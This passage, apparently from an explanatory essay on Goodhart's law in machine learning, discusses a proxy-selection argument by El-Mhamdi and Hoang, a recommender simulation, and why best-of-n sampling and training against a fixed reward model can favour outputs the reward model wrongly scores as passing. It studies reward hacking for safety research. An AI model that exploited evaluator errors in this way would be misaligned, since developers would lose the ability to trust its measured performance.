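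El-Mhamdi and Hoang hope to explain overfitting in the same way, with performance on the training data as the proxy and performance on new data as the true value. A suitable base distribution is hard to find. If we drew networks without looking at the labels, we would need about 10^50,000 draws to match 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels, whereas gradient descent matched them in a single run. If we instead draw networks after training, they may all score 100% on the training data, in which case choosing by that score is the same as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open which distribution describes trained weights and whether their approach can predict overfitting.

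El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommender simulation also leaves open whether the results carry over to trained networks. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of 100,000 had a very low true value, but each candidate was a simple rule with one adjustable number, the size of the first step it takes after a user's response. The proxy was highest at 0.19 and the true value at 0.31, while most of the draws lay between 0.003 and 360. With only one number to vary, 100,000 draws search all reasonable settings finely, but they would cover almost none of the space of a network's weights. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

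They also worry about algorithms that change their surroundings. A company may choose a recommender by its performance on past data, but once deployed, the recommender changes what users want and therefore the data it will face. Each candidate would change the data differently, so validation on past data cannot measure the error this causes, however many examples it uses.

### Where learning theory comes back

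A selection theorem takes the distribution of the reward model's error as given, but training the reward model produces that error. To predict the error before measuring it, we need a theory of how the reward model generalises from its training data, and classical theory doesn't provide a useful one for deep networks.

Even a working theory of the usual kind might not be enough, because it would bound only the average error over ordinary outputs. If a reward model misjudges 1% of outputs, all of its mistakes could lie in the top 1% of scores. An average error rate of e guarantees only that the error rate among the top fraction α of scores is at most e/α. In best-of-100 sampling, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, so a guarantee of 1% average error is almost no help.

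If the outputs come from a known, fixed distribution, people can measure the reward model's errors instead of relying on the theory. Once the reward model's weights are fixed, they can check its scores on a fresh random sample of the base model's outputs. With 1,000 checked outputs, they can estimate the average error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. To estimate the error rate among the top 1% of scores, they would need to check many outputs from that range.

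Training on the proxy changes the distribution of outputs, so those measurements no longer describe it. The trained model may produce outputs that were too rare to appear in the sample, and among outputs with equal scores it may produce false passes more often. If developers also retrain the reward model during this process, its error on each output changes too. Wahi distinguishes this joint adaptation from optimisation against a fixed evaluator, because repairing the evaluator can change which behaviour training reinforces next.

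When training stops, the new model has fixed weights and its own base distribution. People can sample its outputs and measure their true values, and the best-of-n formula again applies exactly to any further filtering. But the KL formula for best-of-n then gives the divergence from the trained model. Wahi points out that adding this to the divergence from training does not, in general, give the total divergence from the original model.
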